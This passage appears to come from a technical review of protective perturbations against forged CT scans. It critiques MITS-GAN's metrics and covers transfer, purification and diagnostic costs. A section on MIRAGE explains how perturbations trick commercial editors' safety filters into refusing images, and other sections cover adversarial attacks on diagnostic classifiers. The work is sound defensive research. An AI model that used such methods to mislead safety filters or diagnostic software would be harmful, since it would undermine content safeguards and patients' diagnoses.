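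Before any edit, MITS-GAN's whole slices are closer to the originals than TAFIM's on every measure, and its patches are closer on every measure except LPIPS. However, MITS-GAN's PSNR of 27.9 dB means a typical error of 4.0% of the intensity range, whereas SPIN, the diffusion defence, limited the change in any pixel to 3.1%. Over a range of 4,000 Hounsfield units, 4.0% would be 160 units, more than the difference between water and fat. Pasqualino and colleagues call the noise imperceptible, but their evidence is example images and these same measures.

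In a separate experiment, Pasqualino and colleagues varied the damage weight, $\alpha$. As it rose from 0.2 to 1, the PSNR of edited patches fell steadily from 18.8 to 11.3 dB and the SSIM fell from 0.881 to 0.740. At $\alpha = 0.2$, MITS-GAN did about as much damage as TAFIM. TAFIM has a similar weight, but they ran it with the settings its developers recommended for photographs of faces. Some of MITS-GAN's lead may come from tuning only one of the two systems. TAFIM also tries to turn each edit into a chosen picture, and the picture that makes tampering obvious isn't necessarily the one furthest from the original.

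The best weight was also the highest one tested, so a higher one might have done more damage. The scores at $\alpha = 1$ are identical to those in the main comparison, which suggests that Pasqualino and colleagues chose the weight on the same scans they used for the final test. They did not report how the weight affected the protected scans before editing, which a hospital would need to know before deciding how much protection to apply.

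### Measurements that do not agree

RMSE and PSNR depend on the same squared error, so each pair of values implies an intensity range:

$$\text{MAX} = \text{RMSE} \times 10^{\text{PSNR}/20}$$

The ranges should match if Pasqualino and colleagues computed both measures on the same scale. They don't:

| Image compared with the original | Range implied for MITS-GAN | Range implied for TAFIM |
|---|---|---|
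| Whole slice, protected | 4,232 | 2,371 |
| Whole slice, protected and then edited | 2,286 | 2,769 |
| Patch, protected | 1,091 | 579 |
| Patch, protected and then edited | 309 | 669 |

A range of 4,232 would be plausible for Hounsfield units, but 309 is smaller than the difference between lung and solid tissue. Averaging over many images doesn't remove the conflict. The average PSNR of a set of images is always at least as high as the PSNR calculated from their average error, so averaging can only make the implied range too large. Any single range would therefore have to be 309 or less, and the typical error in a protected whole slice would be more than half of that range, which is far too large for slices with an SSIM of 0.983.

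The RMSE and PSNR may come from different stages of the processing, since the generator's last layer produces values between −1 and 1 and the software has to rescale the slices at some point. A less likely explanation is that the software measured the range separately for each image. That could explain why patches give lower values than whole slices, since a patch of lung contains less contrast than a slice with bone in it. But it would not easily explain the weight experiment, which always used MITS-GAN and edited patches. Between $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the RMSE rose by only 7%, from 79.0 to 84.3, while the fall in PSNR implies that the error more than doubled.

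The whole-slice error also rises more than CT-GAN's small edit seems able to explain. According to *GAN-based medical image small region forgery detection via a two-stage cascade framework*, the edit covers less than 0.4% of a 512 by 512 slice, so it should barely change an average over the whole slice. In the MITS-GAN patches, editing raised the mean squared error from about 2,557 to 7,115. Spread over a slice with 256 times as many pixels, that increase is about 18, which would raise the whole-slice RMSE from 169.48 to 169.53, not to the 198.3 reported in the MITS-GAN paper.

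TAFIM's results are even stranger. The SSIM of its protected slices rises from 0.945 to 0.981 after CT-GAN edits them, but inserting or removing a tumour should not improve the rest of the scan. Either the edited and unedited figures come from different slices or scales, or the editing software changed far more than the patch. The whole-slice figures after editing are best ignored when judging the protection.

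The remaining figures, for the patches, consistently show that MITS-GAN did more damage than TAFIM. SSIM fell from 0.992 to 0.740 with MITS-GAN and from 0.972 to 0.866 with TAFIM. But readers can't convert the damage into Hounsfield units, and the paper doesn't report the number of edits or how much the results varied. An average of 11.3 dB could mean that every forgery came out badly, or that most were ruined but some were flawless, and an attacker would need only one flawless forgery.

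### The comparisons that are missing

The most important omission is also the easiest to fix. Pasqualino and colleagues did not report what CT-GAN's edits score on unprotected scans. Even a perfect forgery scores badly against the original, because its purpose is to look different. Take a patch of lung at −850 Hounsfield units in which CT-GAN draws a nodule 12 pixels across at −50. About 113 of the 1,024 pixels change by 800 units each, so

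$$\text{RMSE} = 800 \times \sqrt{\frac{113}{1024}} \approx 266$$

Over a range of 1,500 units, that is a PSNR of 15.0 dB. By this measure, the flawless forgery would count as more damaged than TAFIM's edited patches, which score 18.5 dB. Only the drop from 15.0 dB to MITS-GAN's 11.3 dB would be due to the protection. The 15.0 dB baseline is invented, and the true one could be higher or lower. Without the true baseline, nobody can tell how much of the reported damage comes from the tumour itself.

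A second control would be to add random noise of the same strength as the protection, as Salman and colleagues did for PhotoGuard. This would show whether training against CT-GAN achieved more than altering the surrounding tissue at random.

Separate results for injection and removal would help too, because the two would fail differently. A badly drawn tumour may look like a scanning fault, and the radiologist might order another scan. A botched removal may leave a strange patch that the radiologist investigates, which would still help the patient. But if the patch is only a little too smooth, the radiologist may see nothing wrong. The published averages don't separate these cases, and they may not include removals at all.

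Researchers can't answer these questions by measuring image distances. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) makes the same criticism of how researchers judge protections for ordinary photographs, which is usually by PSNR or LPIPS. It proposes an "immunization success rate" instead, with multimodal AI models helping to judge whether the protection worked. For CT scans, radiologists are the natural judges. MITS-GAN's stated purpose is to make tampered scans easier for people to identify, but the study included no human readers. In a fair trial, radiologists would read the same scans with and without protection, and with and without an edit, and give a diagnosis before anyone mentioned forgery. The trial would need protected but unedited scans because the protection itself could hide a small nodule or create something that looks like one.

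Diagnostic software needs the same test. A screening model might misread protected scans that look normal to a radiologist. It might also report cancer in a patch that a radiologist would reject as garbled, so the forgery would succeed wherever the software acts alone.

Finally, MITS-GAN was tested only against CT-GAN, the model used in its training. In 2023, Zingarini and colleagues had already released 8,577 manipulated samples from their three GAN and diffusion editors, along with their code. Running those editors on protected scans would have shown whether MITS-GAN disrupts lesion editors in general or only CT-GAN. There is reason to expect that it disrupts only CT-GAN, because *MIRAGE* notes that protective perturbations made for one diffusion model do not transfer to another.

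### Replications and later work

No other group appears to have published a replication of MITS-GAN, and there seems to be no later protection model built for medical scans. Researchers in the field still work mostly on faces. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, from November 2026, found that researchers had tested most earlier defences on a few face datasets, most often CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits.

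Replicating the published tables would take some effort. The README has instructions for training MITS-GAN, saving the protected images and opening them in CT-GAN's editing program, but not for reproducing the tables. A replication could start with the unprotected baseline, which requires no new training, by running CT-GAN on the original test scans and computing the same four measures.

*Diagnosphere*, by a different group (Jadhav, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), proposes a cloud system for storing and analysing scans that would run MITS-GAN on each scan at upload. When a doctor later opened the scan, a diffusion-based detector would look for signs of tampering, and the diagnostic software would give less weight to suspicious slices. The paper attributes MITS-GAN to the wrong researchers and repeats the MITS-GAN paper's claim that the noise is imperceptible. The two defences could also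 interfere with each other. MITS-GAN redraws slices with a generative model, and the detector looks for traces of such models, so it might flag every protected scan as a forgery.

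## Does the protection survive other editors, image processing and hospital use?

Pasqualino and colleagues tested MITS-GAN only against CT-GAN, and did not report compressing or filtering the protected scans first. In harder tests on photographs, most protections did little against commercial editors and weakened under ordinary image processing, though some newer designs hold up better. In hospitals, many of the people who might forge a scan can get the unprotected original. The perturbation also changes an image that doctors measure as well as look at.

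### Editors that the defender did not have

Protection carries over well between closely related editors. Lee and colleagues computed their universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then tested it on two other versions of Stable Diffusion and on InstructPix2Pix, an editor built from the same model. They measured how much of the original picture survived an edit by comparing a recognition network's features for the original and edited images, on a scale where 1 means identical.

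| Editor | Similarity after editing the unprotected image | Similarity after editing the protected image |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, used to compute the pattern | 0.744 | 0.673 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.743 | 0.675 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.694 | 0.616 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.810 | 0.729 |

The pattern lowered the similarity about as much on the unfamiliar editors as on the familiar one. In one example, editing a protected picture of a bus produced an unrelated human figure. But these four editors share much of their design, so this was a mild test.

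Commercial editors are much harder to disrupt. In June 2026, *MIRAGE* tested 148 photographs on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. It computed several earlier protections against Flux Klein, a recent open editor, and then sent the protected photographs to the commercial editors. The protections included TDAE, which was designed to transfer between editors, and the method from *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to withstand image processing. The table gives the share of edits that each protection stopped.

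| Protection | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, full version | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The four earlier methods did damage Flux's edits, so their poor results on the commercial editors reflect a failure to transfer. Their true effect on those editors may be even smaller than the table suggests, because an AI model judged whether each edit had failed, and the results include no failure rate for unprotected photographs, which commercial editors also sometimes get wrong.

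MIRAGE does so much better because it leaves the editor alone. Commercial services screen uploaded images for prohibited content before editing them, and MIRAGE makes an innocent photograph look prohibited to the screening software. It searches for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le B} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(x+\delta,\, T)$$

where $T$ is a small set of sexually explicit pictures and phrases, and $\phi_i$ is the average similarity between the photograph's features and theirs according to public model $i$. The limit $B$ on the change to any pixel was 16/255 of the brightness range in the main tests. The services' own filters are private, but they all look for much the same content, so a perturbation that misleads eight public models usually misleads the filters too. At half the usual limit, increasing the number of models from four to eight raised GPT-Image's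 refusals from 77% to 90%.

A defender could do the same for scans by training against several lesion editors at once, such as the three from Zingarini and colleagues. MIRAGE itself would do little against them, because it works by triggering a filter, and a model that an attacker runs privately, such as CT-GAN, has none. The MIRAGE researchers also tried adding a PhotoGuard-style objective aimed at a known local editor, and they show a few photographs on which the combination stopped both kinds of editing. However, this again requires a copy of the attacker's model.

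A commercial AI system that refuses to edit a protected scan might also refuse to help a doctor interpret it. MIRAGE also takes 15 minutes to process a photograph of about a million pixels on one graphics card. At that rate, a 600-slice scan would take about six days.

### Editors that follow the prompt anyway

A perturbation can change an editor's output and still leave the attacker with the edit they wanted. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (Tang, Ayambem and colleagues, 2025) tested PhotoGuard on photographs from a collection of about 8,000, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the editor. An AI model wrote two prompts for each photograph. One stayed close to the original caption, for instance changing a girl in a pink dress to a boy in a blue shirt, and the other described something quite different, such as two cats on a couch. The researchers edited each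 photograph and its protected copy from the same five random starting points, and two scoring programs rated how well each result matched the prompt.

With the close prompts, the edit of the protected copy matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the original for 54% of the photographs by one program's scores and 62% by the other's. With the distant prompts, the figures were 62% and 68%. Tang and colleagues also tested changes of artistic style. The figures for PhotoGuard were then 78% and 68%, and those for Mist and Glaze, two protections designed for artworks, were between 54% and 57% on paintings.

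A perturbation with no effect on prompt-following would score about 50%, or slightly more because ties count. The lowest figures therefore show little except that the protection did not help, while the highest suggest that it made the editor follow prompts more closely. Tang and colleagues explain this by arguing that a diffusion model replaces whatever it treats as noise, so a noisier starting image gives the prompt more influence. Plain random noise produced the same trend, which supports their explanation.

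This did not test transfer, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 belongs to the family that these protections mostly target. It also measured only how well the edits matched the prompt. If an edit showed exactly what the attacker requested but did not preserve the person in the photograph, the protection would count as failing here but as succeeding in the tests by Lee and colleagues, who measured resemblance to the original.

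### From photographs to scans

All of these tests used photographs, generated pictures or artworks. A forged scan has to show the requested lesion within the patient's own anatomy, so losing the resemblance to the original would spoil an X-ray edited with a general-purpose tool. This loss matters less with CT-GAN and diffusion editors that work inside a mask, because they leave the surrounding anatomy alone. A protection against them has to damage the lesion itself.

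The poor transfer to unfamiliar editors probably does carry over, since it comes from differences between the networks, whatever the images show.

The percentages should not be applied to scans, partly because CT scans have no colour. When the MIRAGE researchers converted 48 protected photographs of people to greyscale, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 90% on GPT-Image, 85% on Grok and 77% on Gemini, so part of the perturbation was evidently in the colours. A perturbation computed for greyscale images might do better, but it would have one channel to work with instead of three.

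### Why compression and denoising weaken a perturbation

Purification is any processing that weakens a perturbation in an image, intentionally or not. JPEG compression is the simplest case. As *DCT-Shield* describes, JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result.

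Suppose a pattern has a strength of 37 and the step size is 10. JPEG divides 37 by 10 and rounds 3.7 to 4, so the pattern has a strength of 40 in the decompressed image. If a perturbation had raised the strength to 39, JPEG would have rounded 3.9 to 4 as well, and the perturbation would be gone. JPEG uses larger steps for fine detail, which people hardly notice, and most protective perturbations are concentrated in fine detail.

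A denoiser, by contrast, has learned what typical images look like and makes unusual images more typical. Because the perturbation made a typical photograph less typical, denoising tends to remove the perturbation and keep the picture. Even a perturbation that people can't see may not survive. Kim and colleagues found that perturbations too faint for people to notice often stand out clearly when software measures how much of an image's variation lies in fine detail.

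Zeng, Cao and Lin (2025), in *GuardDoor*, measured how much image processing weakened protection on 400 faces and paintings. An AI model rated from 0 to 10 how badly each protection disrupted the edit. PhotoGuard's score fell from 5.6 to 4.5 after JPEG compression. EditShield, another protection for photographs, fell from 6.1 to 4.6. Denoising with a diffusion model instead lowered the scores to 4.5 and 4.8. Zeng and colleagues do not report scores for unprotected images after the same processing, so a score of 4.5 does not show that most of the protection survived.

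The effect of the universal perturbation is easier to judge, because Lee and colleagues do report a score for unprotected images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the perturbation lowered the similarity between the edit and the original by 0.071. After JPEG compression the reduction was 0.046, about 65% of the initial effect. After three kinds of processing based on diffusion models, between 30% and 86% of the effect remained.

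Ordinary hospital processing would weaken perturbations. Radiology software routinely combines thin CT slices into thicker ones and recalculates a scan from another angle, and both operations average neighbouring voxels. If an attacker edited a scan after such a step, the protection would already be weaker.

### Perturbations designed to survive processing

Defenders can simulate the processing during training, as TAFIM does with JPEG compression, but this works best against the kinds of processing they anticipated. EditShield's training simulates smoothing. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, slight random noise lowered its score only from 6.1 to 5.9, but JPEG compression lowered it by a quarter. MIRAGE's training includes random cropping, resizing, blurring and compression, and the services still refused all 48 test photographs after blurring, shrinking or JPEG compression. Refusals fell to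 between 56% and 78% after denoising with a diffusion model, and to between 6% and 11% when an attacker who knew the method worked directly against it.

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) argues that diffusion-based denoising is hard to prepare for because its output is unpredictable at the very fine scale on which perturbations work. A perturbation tuned to survive one pass may therefore not survive the next. Its proposed method controls the fine detail in each small patch of the image that the denoiser predicts.

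*DCT-Shield* deals with JPEG compression by changing the rounded numbers directly. In the example above, it might change the 4 to a 5, giving a strength of 50 instead of 40. Compressing the image again with the same step size preserves that difference. A much larger step, such as 40, would remove it, because both strengths would then round to 1. The defender therefore decides in advance how much compression the protection should withstand. Withstanding heavier compression requires larger changes, which are easier to see.

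BlurGuard makes the perturbation resemble natural image content. It adds a blurred perturbation to the image, $\hat{x} = x + \mathcal{G}_\sigma(\delta)$, where $\sigma$ sets the amount of blur, and chooses the blur separately for each region of the picture. To do so, it minimises

$$\max_b \left| \log \frac{S_b(\hat{x})}{S_b(x)} \right|$$

Here $S_b$ is the average strength of the image's patterns in band $b$, and the bands run from smooth shading to fine detail. The expression is zero when protection leaves the balance between the bands unchanged. Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker would try several kinds of processing on each image and keep the best result. On one measure, BlurGuard retained up to 93% of its effect, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Yet it stopped fewer than one in ten edits by the commercial services, so a perturbation that resists purification does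 not necessarily transfer to other editors.

### Perturbations that reveal purification

Another approach is to let purification succeed but make it obvious. Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, combine an ordinary protective perturbation with a fragile hidden message. They developed their method, Anti-Tamper Perturbation, for online services that learn a person's face from a few photographs and then generate new pictures of that person. Software first converts the photograph $I$ into pattern strengths, much as JPEG does. A secret random mask $M$ then assigns half of these values to the message and half to the protection:

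$$P(I) = F^{-1}\left[M \odot P_{\text{message}}(F(I)) + (1-M) \odot P_{\text{protect}}(F(I))\right]$$

The function $F$ converts pixels into pattern strengths, and $F^{-1}$ converts them back. The mask stops the protection from damaging the message. Each pixel still depends on both sets of values, so almost any processing of the pixels corrupts the message. The service reads the message before generating anything and refuses the request if too many bits are wrong.

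Li and colleagues tested this on photographs of 100 people, combining their message with each of four existing protections. Every combination stopped 100% of attempts after compression, resizing or denoising, whereas the existing protections alone lost much of their effect. The protection's success rate fell to 33% if the attacker knew both the mask and the conversion settings, but knowing only one was not enough.

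The method depends on the service to perform the check. If attackers edit the image on their own computer, nothing checks the message, and only the method's ordinary perturbation protects the image. A photograph that never carried a message would presumably fail the check too, so the service would need to know which images should have one.

A hospital could move the check to the radiologist's workstation and require every scan to carry a message. Routine resampling or lossy compression would then set off alarms. Embedding the message would also alter the scan's pixels, whereas a digital signature can verify a file without changing them.

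GuardDoor also depends on the editor's owner, who retrains part of the editor so that any image carrying a certain faint pattern produces a black picture. Its disruption score was almost 10 out of 10 before processing and still 7.2 after the most damaging processing that Zeng and colleagues tried. Like any protection that needs the owner's cooperation, it can't stop a forger who uses a private copy of CT-GAN.

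### Protection has to come before the attacker

The defender has to act first, which Zhang and colleagues call a first-mover disadvantage. Their survey lists 34 protections against generative models. Researchers had tested 18 of them against deliberate attempts at removal, not always with good results, and had not shown sustained real-world use of any of the 34.

A hospital may not be able to protect a scan before an attacker reaches it. Kim and colleagues assume that only the defender ever has the original image. That is reasonable for a person who protects a photograph before posting it, but a scan passes through a workstation, a network and a PACS server before a radiologist opens it.

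Pasqualino and colleagues make this worse by proposing that hospitals protect scans later, in the background. They argue that protection during the scan is unnecessary and would slow the scanner down. But a background process might not protect a scan until after the radiologist has read it, which is too late to prevent an attack from affecting the diagnosis.

MITS-GAN could also protect a forgery. If an attacker added a tumour while the scan was waiting to be protected, MITS-GAN would process the forged slices like any others. The tumour would still look convincing, and anyone who tried to remove it with CT-GAN would leave visible damage.

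A neural network that protects each slice in a single pass is fast, so there is little technical reason to delay protection. Running it on the scanner's workstation, before the scan enters the hospital network, would eliminate most of the time during which the scan is unprotected. It would not stop an attacker who controls that workstation.

The protection also wouldn't stop insiders, who can edit the unprotected original and so have no perturbation to remove. Their forgeries would lack the protective perturbation, but this would reveal the tampering only if someone checked for it.

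Hospital archives already hold years of unprotected scans, with copies in backups, at other hospitals, on patients' discs and in research collections. Protecting the archive now would not protect those copies. It might still hinder an intruder who breaks in later and edits files for extortion, unless the intruder can find an unprotected copy in a backup.

The assumption that an attacker does not have the original scan is most realistic when the scan leaves the hospital. The hospital might give a patient who plans to exaggerate an injury only a protected copy on disc, and an insurer might accept only copies that came through the patient. The patient would then at least have to use an editor that the protection does not disrupt, or purify the image first. However, an honest patient's next doctor would also receive a copy altered by the protection.

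### What the perturbation costs a diagnosis

Protections for photographs change the image by similar amounts. Compared with the originals, the protected images have a PSNR of 29.4 dB for the universal perturbation, 27.7 dB for GuardDoor and 27.6 dB for DCT-Shield. These values correspond to typical errors of 3.4% to 4.2% of the brightness range. On a CT scan displayed over a range of 1,500 Hounsfield units, that would be about 50 to 63 units. MITS-GAN's whole slices have a PSNR in the same range, but its measurements conflict, so the same conversion would be unreliable.

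An error of 50 units might pass unnoticed on a screen and still spoil a measurement. To estimate emphysema, a disease that destroys the lung's air sacs, software commonly counts the voxels below −950 Hounsfield units. Take a patch of healthy lung at −870 units in which ordinary scanner noise has a standard deviation of 20. Almost no voxels fall below the threshold. If protection adds an independent error of 50 units, the combined standard deviation is

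$$\sqrt{20^2 + 50^2} \approx 54$$

The threshold is now only about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 7% of the healthy voxels will count as emphysema.

Averaging reduces the error in some other measurements. Doctors often judge a lump in the adrenal gland by its mean density, and a value of 10 units or less on a scan without contrast dye suggests that the lump is harmless. If 100 voxels have independent errors of 50 units each, the error in their mean is about $50/\sqrt{100} = 5$ units, which could still move a borderline lump across the limit.

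A perturbation designed to survive purification would average out less, because to survive blurring it must change neighbouring voxels together. If they moved in blocks of 25, the same 100 voxels would contain only four independent errors, and the average would typically be wrong by $50/\sqrt{4} = 25$ units. Making the protection more robust to smoothing can therefore make the averages that doctors rely on less accurate.

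The protection weakens sharply as the perturbation gets smaller. MIRAGE tested four limits on the size of the perturbation, using photographs of people. For scale, the second column below converts each limit to Hounsfield units for a CT scan displayed over a range of 1,500 units. The other columns show how often each service refused to edit the photographs.

| Largest change to a pixel | Equivalent on CT | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
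|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 12 units | 7.1% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| 4/255 | 24 units | 50.0% | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| 8/255 | 47 units | 89.6% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| 16/255 | 94 units | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A change of 12 units gave almost no protection, though it might be acceptable for many purposes. Lesion editors could be easier or harder to disrupt than these services' filters, so the table shows only how steep the trade-off between image change and protection can be.

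Diagnostic software may be more sensitive than doctors to the protection. Zhang and colleagues note that a perturbation computed on one model often deceives another, independently trained model. This seems to happen more readily with image classifiers than with image editors, judging by how easily MIRAGE misled private filters when earlier protections had failed on the editors behind them. Many diagnostic programs are classifiers, so a protection might fail to disrupt an attacker's editor that it wasn't computed on, yet change the answer of the hospital's own software, especially if the protection was designed to transfer as widely as possible.

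Radiology guidelines set different limits on lossy compression for different kinds of examination. Those limits don't directly apply to protective perturbations, because compression discards detail whose loss people are least likely to notice, while a protective perturbation is calculated to change how a network responds. A hospital would need separate perturbation limits for tasks such as finding small nodules, measuring density and tracking growth.

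A hospital could avoid most of the harm to diagnosis by keeping an unprotected master copy. If an attack visibly damaged a protected scan, the hospital could also use the master to see the patient's true anatomy instead of scanning the patient again.

But the master is also the copy that an attacker would most like to edit. If radiologists diagnose from it, an attacker can deceive them by forging it, and the protected version makes no difference. Radiologists who use the protected version instead lose accuracy, and the hospital still has to keep the master away from intruders and insiders. A reversible perturbation, like those that Zhang and colleagues list among privacy filters for faces, could let authorized readers recover the original values without a second copy, but the hospital would then have to guard the means of reversing it as carefully as it would the master.

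## Can diagnostic models be trained to resist altered scans?

Training can make diagnostic models resist faint noise in a scan, but it usually makes them less accurate on ordinary images. The same training does not protect them against a forged tumour, because a model that reports a convincing forgery has read the image correctly. To flag such a scan as suspect, the software needs additional information, such as examples of forgeries or the patient's earlier scans. Researchers have tested very little of this on edited lesions.

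### The training loop

Adversarial training of a diagnostic model follows the two steps that Mądry and colleagues set out. The software first perturbs a batch of labelled scans within the bound $\varepsilon$ to increase the model's error. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on those scans, which keep their original labels.

Computing new perturbations for every batch slows training. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) perturbed every second batch, with five shifts per image, and their training schedule grew from 144 to 192 hours for each type of scan.

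Some versions balance the original image against the perturbed one. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used a version called TRADES:

$$L = \ell(y, f(x)) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the model's error on the original image $x$ with label $y$. The second measures how much adding the perturbation $\delta$ changes the model's probabilities. The weight $\beta$, which they set to 5, controls how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

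Mouton and colleagues limited changes to 4/255 of the brightness range, or about 24 Hounsfield units on a CT scan displayed over a range of 1,500 units. The training prepares the model for changes up to this limit but does not guarantee that it will resist larger ones.

### What it gains and what it costs

Small changes to a scan can mislead diagnostic models that haven't been trained to resist them. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cites tests in which perturbations of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is about 6 Hounsfield units on the same CT display, which is less than ordinary scanner noise.

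Three recent studies show how much adversarial training helps. Mouton and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of small medical images. Pramana and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions about eight types of medical image, using about 89,000 image-question pairs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, worked on segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure instead of naming a disease. Their networks outlined lung nodules on CT, and they scored the results by the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the model's outline $P$ overlaps with the radiologists' outline $G$:

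$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

In each cell below, the first value is for ordinary training and the second for adversarial training.

| Study and task | Original images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, tissue under a microscope | 88.6% / 76.1% | About 0% / 57% to 74% across the five collections |
| Pramana and colleagues, questions about images | 95.4% / 92.8% | 26.1% / 82.3% |
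| Lu and colleagues, outlines of lung nodules (Dice) | 86.7 / not reported | 37.6 / 76.3 |

Across their five collections, Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on original images by between 2% and 12%. Another of their experiments helps to explain the loss. For each training image, they computed a faint perturbation that made an ordinary model choose a wrong class picked at random, and then gave the image that wrong label. To a specialist, the altered images would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels. Yet a new model trained only on them scored 59.2% on real tissue images, where guessing would score 11%. The faint patterns therefore carry real diagnostic information, and a model that has learned to ignore them has less of it to use.

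Hardening also reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that models hardened at the same bound scored between 50% and 84% on clean images, compared with 93.6% for the best ordinary model. The medical losses look smaller, but the medical models had far fewer classes to choose between.

Adversarial training does not always lower accuracy on unaltered scans. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, found that plain adversarial training lowered it on lung ultrasound but not on chest X-rays or mammograms. On the mammograms, however, the training also gave little protection. Under most attacks, the adversarially trained model was at most about five percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one.

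These studies may overestimate how accurate the models are under attack. The attack that Pramana and colleagues used reduced their ordinary model's accuracy to 26%, while Mouton and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks that reduced theirs almost to zero. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Lu and colleagues report that their network scored 87.1 under attack after adversarial training, compared with 87.3 on clean images without that training. Because this difference is so small, the network should be tested against a stronger attack. They also say that the network became robust without losing accuracy on clean images, but their tables omit its clean score after adversarial training.

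Training on clean medical images can make a model more vulnerable to attack. Before Pramana and colleagues trained their model, it answered 78.0% of questions correctly on original images and 59.5% under attack. Ordinary medical training raised its accuracy on original images to 95.4% but lowered its accuracy under attack to 26.1%.

Adversarial training might also help the hospital's own diagnostic software tolerate protective perturbations, which can disrupt it. Nobody appears to have tried this with MITS-GAN. The perturbation bound used in training would have to cover the protection's changes, which can exceed 24 units.

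### Noise leaves the evidence alone

All of this training assumes that the original label is still correct for the perturbed scan. This is true for bounded noise, which neither adds nor removes a nodule, so a radiologist would give the same diagnosis as before. Zhou and colleagues point out that a radiologist who reviews the scan can catch this kind of attack, because the software's answer doesn't match the image.

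An injected tumour changes the evidence used for diagnosis. Suppose an attacker adds a 14 mm nodule to a healthy patient's CT scan, drawing it at −50 Hounsfield units in lung that measures −850. If the software reports a suspicious nodule, it has read the pixels correctly, but the diagnosis is wrong because the pixels no longer describe the patient. A radiologist who checks the result will probably agree with it, but this does little to confirm the diagnosis because the radiologist and the software have relied on the same forged image.

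The added nodule changes each voxel by 800 units, about 33 times the bound of 24. Raising the bound to cover it would defeat the purpose of the software, because a model whose answer stayed the same when someone added the nodule would also miss a real nodule of the same size and density.

A mathematical guarantee has the same limit. Pramana and colleagues describe randomised smoothing, in which software runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and takes the commonest answer. No perturbation with a total size below $R$ can then change that answer:

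$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and probabilities of 99% and 1%, the guaranteed radius $R$ is about 0.58. If pixels are 0.7 mm wide, the forged nodule covers about 314 of them in its middle slice, and each changes by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the whole change is $0.53 \times \sqrt{314} \approx 9.4$, about 16 times the guaranteed radius. Pramana and colleagues give the method but no guaranteed radii for their model, because calculating them for large models takes a lot of computing power.

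Hardened models may even depend more than ordinary ones on the signs of disease that a forger draws. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses classifiers to steer a diffusion model that edits retinal images, and explains that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers produce meaningful signs of disease more effectively than those of ordinary classifiers. Relying on visible signs of disease makes a model better at reading scans, but a convincing forgery contains those signs too. None of the training studies above tested its hardened models on injected or removed lesions.

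Removing a tumour creates a different problem, because the altered scan may contain no evidence of it. CT-GAN overwrites the tumour with generated tissue, so the result could be identical to the scan of a patient who never had one. Any model that receives only the image must then give both patients the same diagnosis. Some tumours leave signs outside the edited region that a model could use, such as swollen lymph nodes, but a small, isolated nodule may leave none.

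### Training on generated edits

A developer who trains a diagnostic model on edited scans has to decide how to label them. If the labels describe what the images show, as in the training Gurram and colleagues tried with erased lesions, the model interprets scans more accurately but becomes easier to fool with altered ones.

If the label describes the patient instead, the model must classify a scan with an injected nodule as healthy and a scan with a similar real nodule as diseased. It can do so only by learning the traces that the generator leaves. The model would give the right answer for the healthy patient in the example, but because it doesn't report the forgeries it detects, nobody would learn that an intruder had been in the archive. It might also dismiss a real nodule that resembled the generator's output, again without alerting anyone.

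Some edits fall between noise and a changed diagnosis. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to redraw X-rays so that classifiers misread them. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn images when the classifier looked for one disease, but for only 73.8% when it looked for 15.

Pal and colleagues also describe retraining the classifiers on the redrawn images under their original labels. This is sound if the clinical reading has not changed, but if the redrawing has removed signs of disease, the classifier learns to report disease that the image doesn't show. That would tend to produce false alarms in healthy patients.

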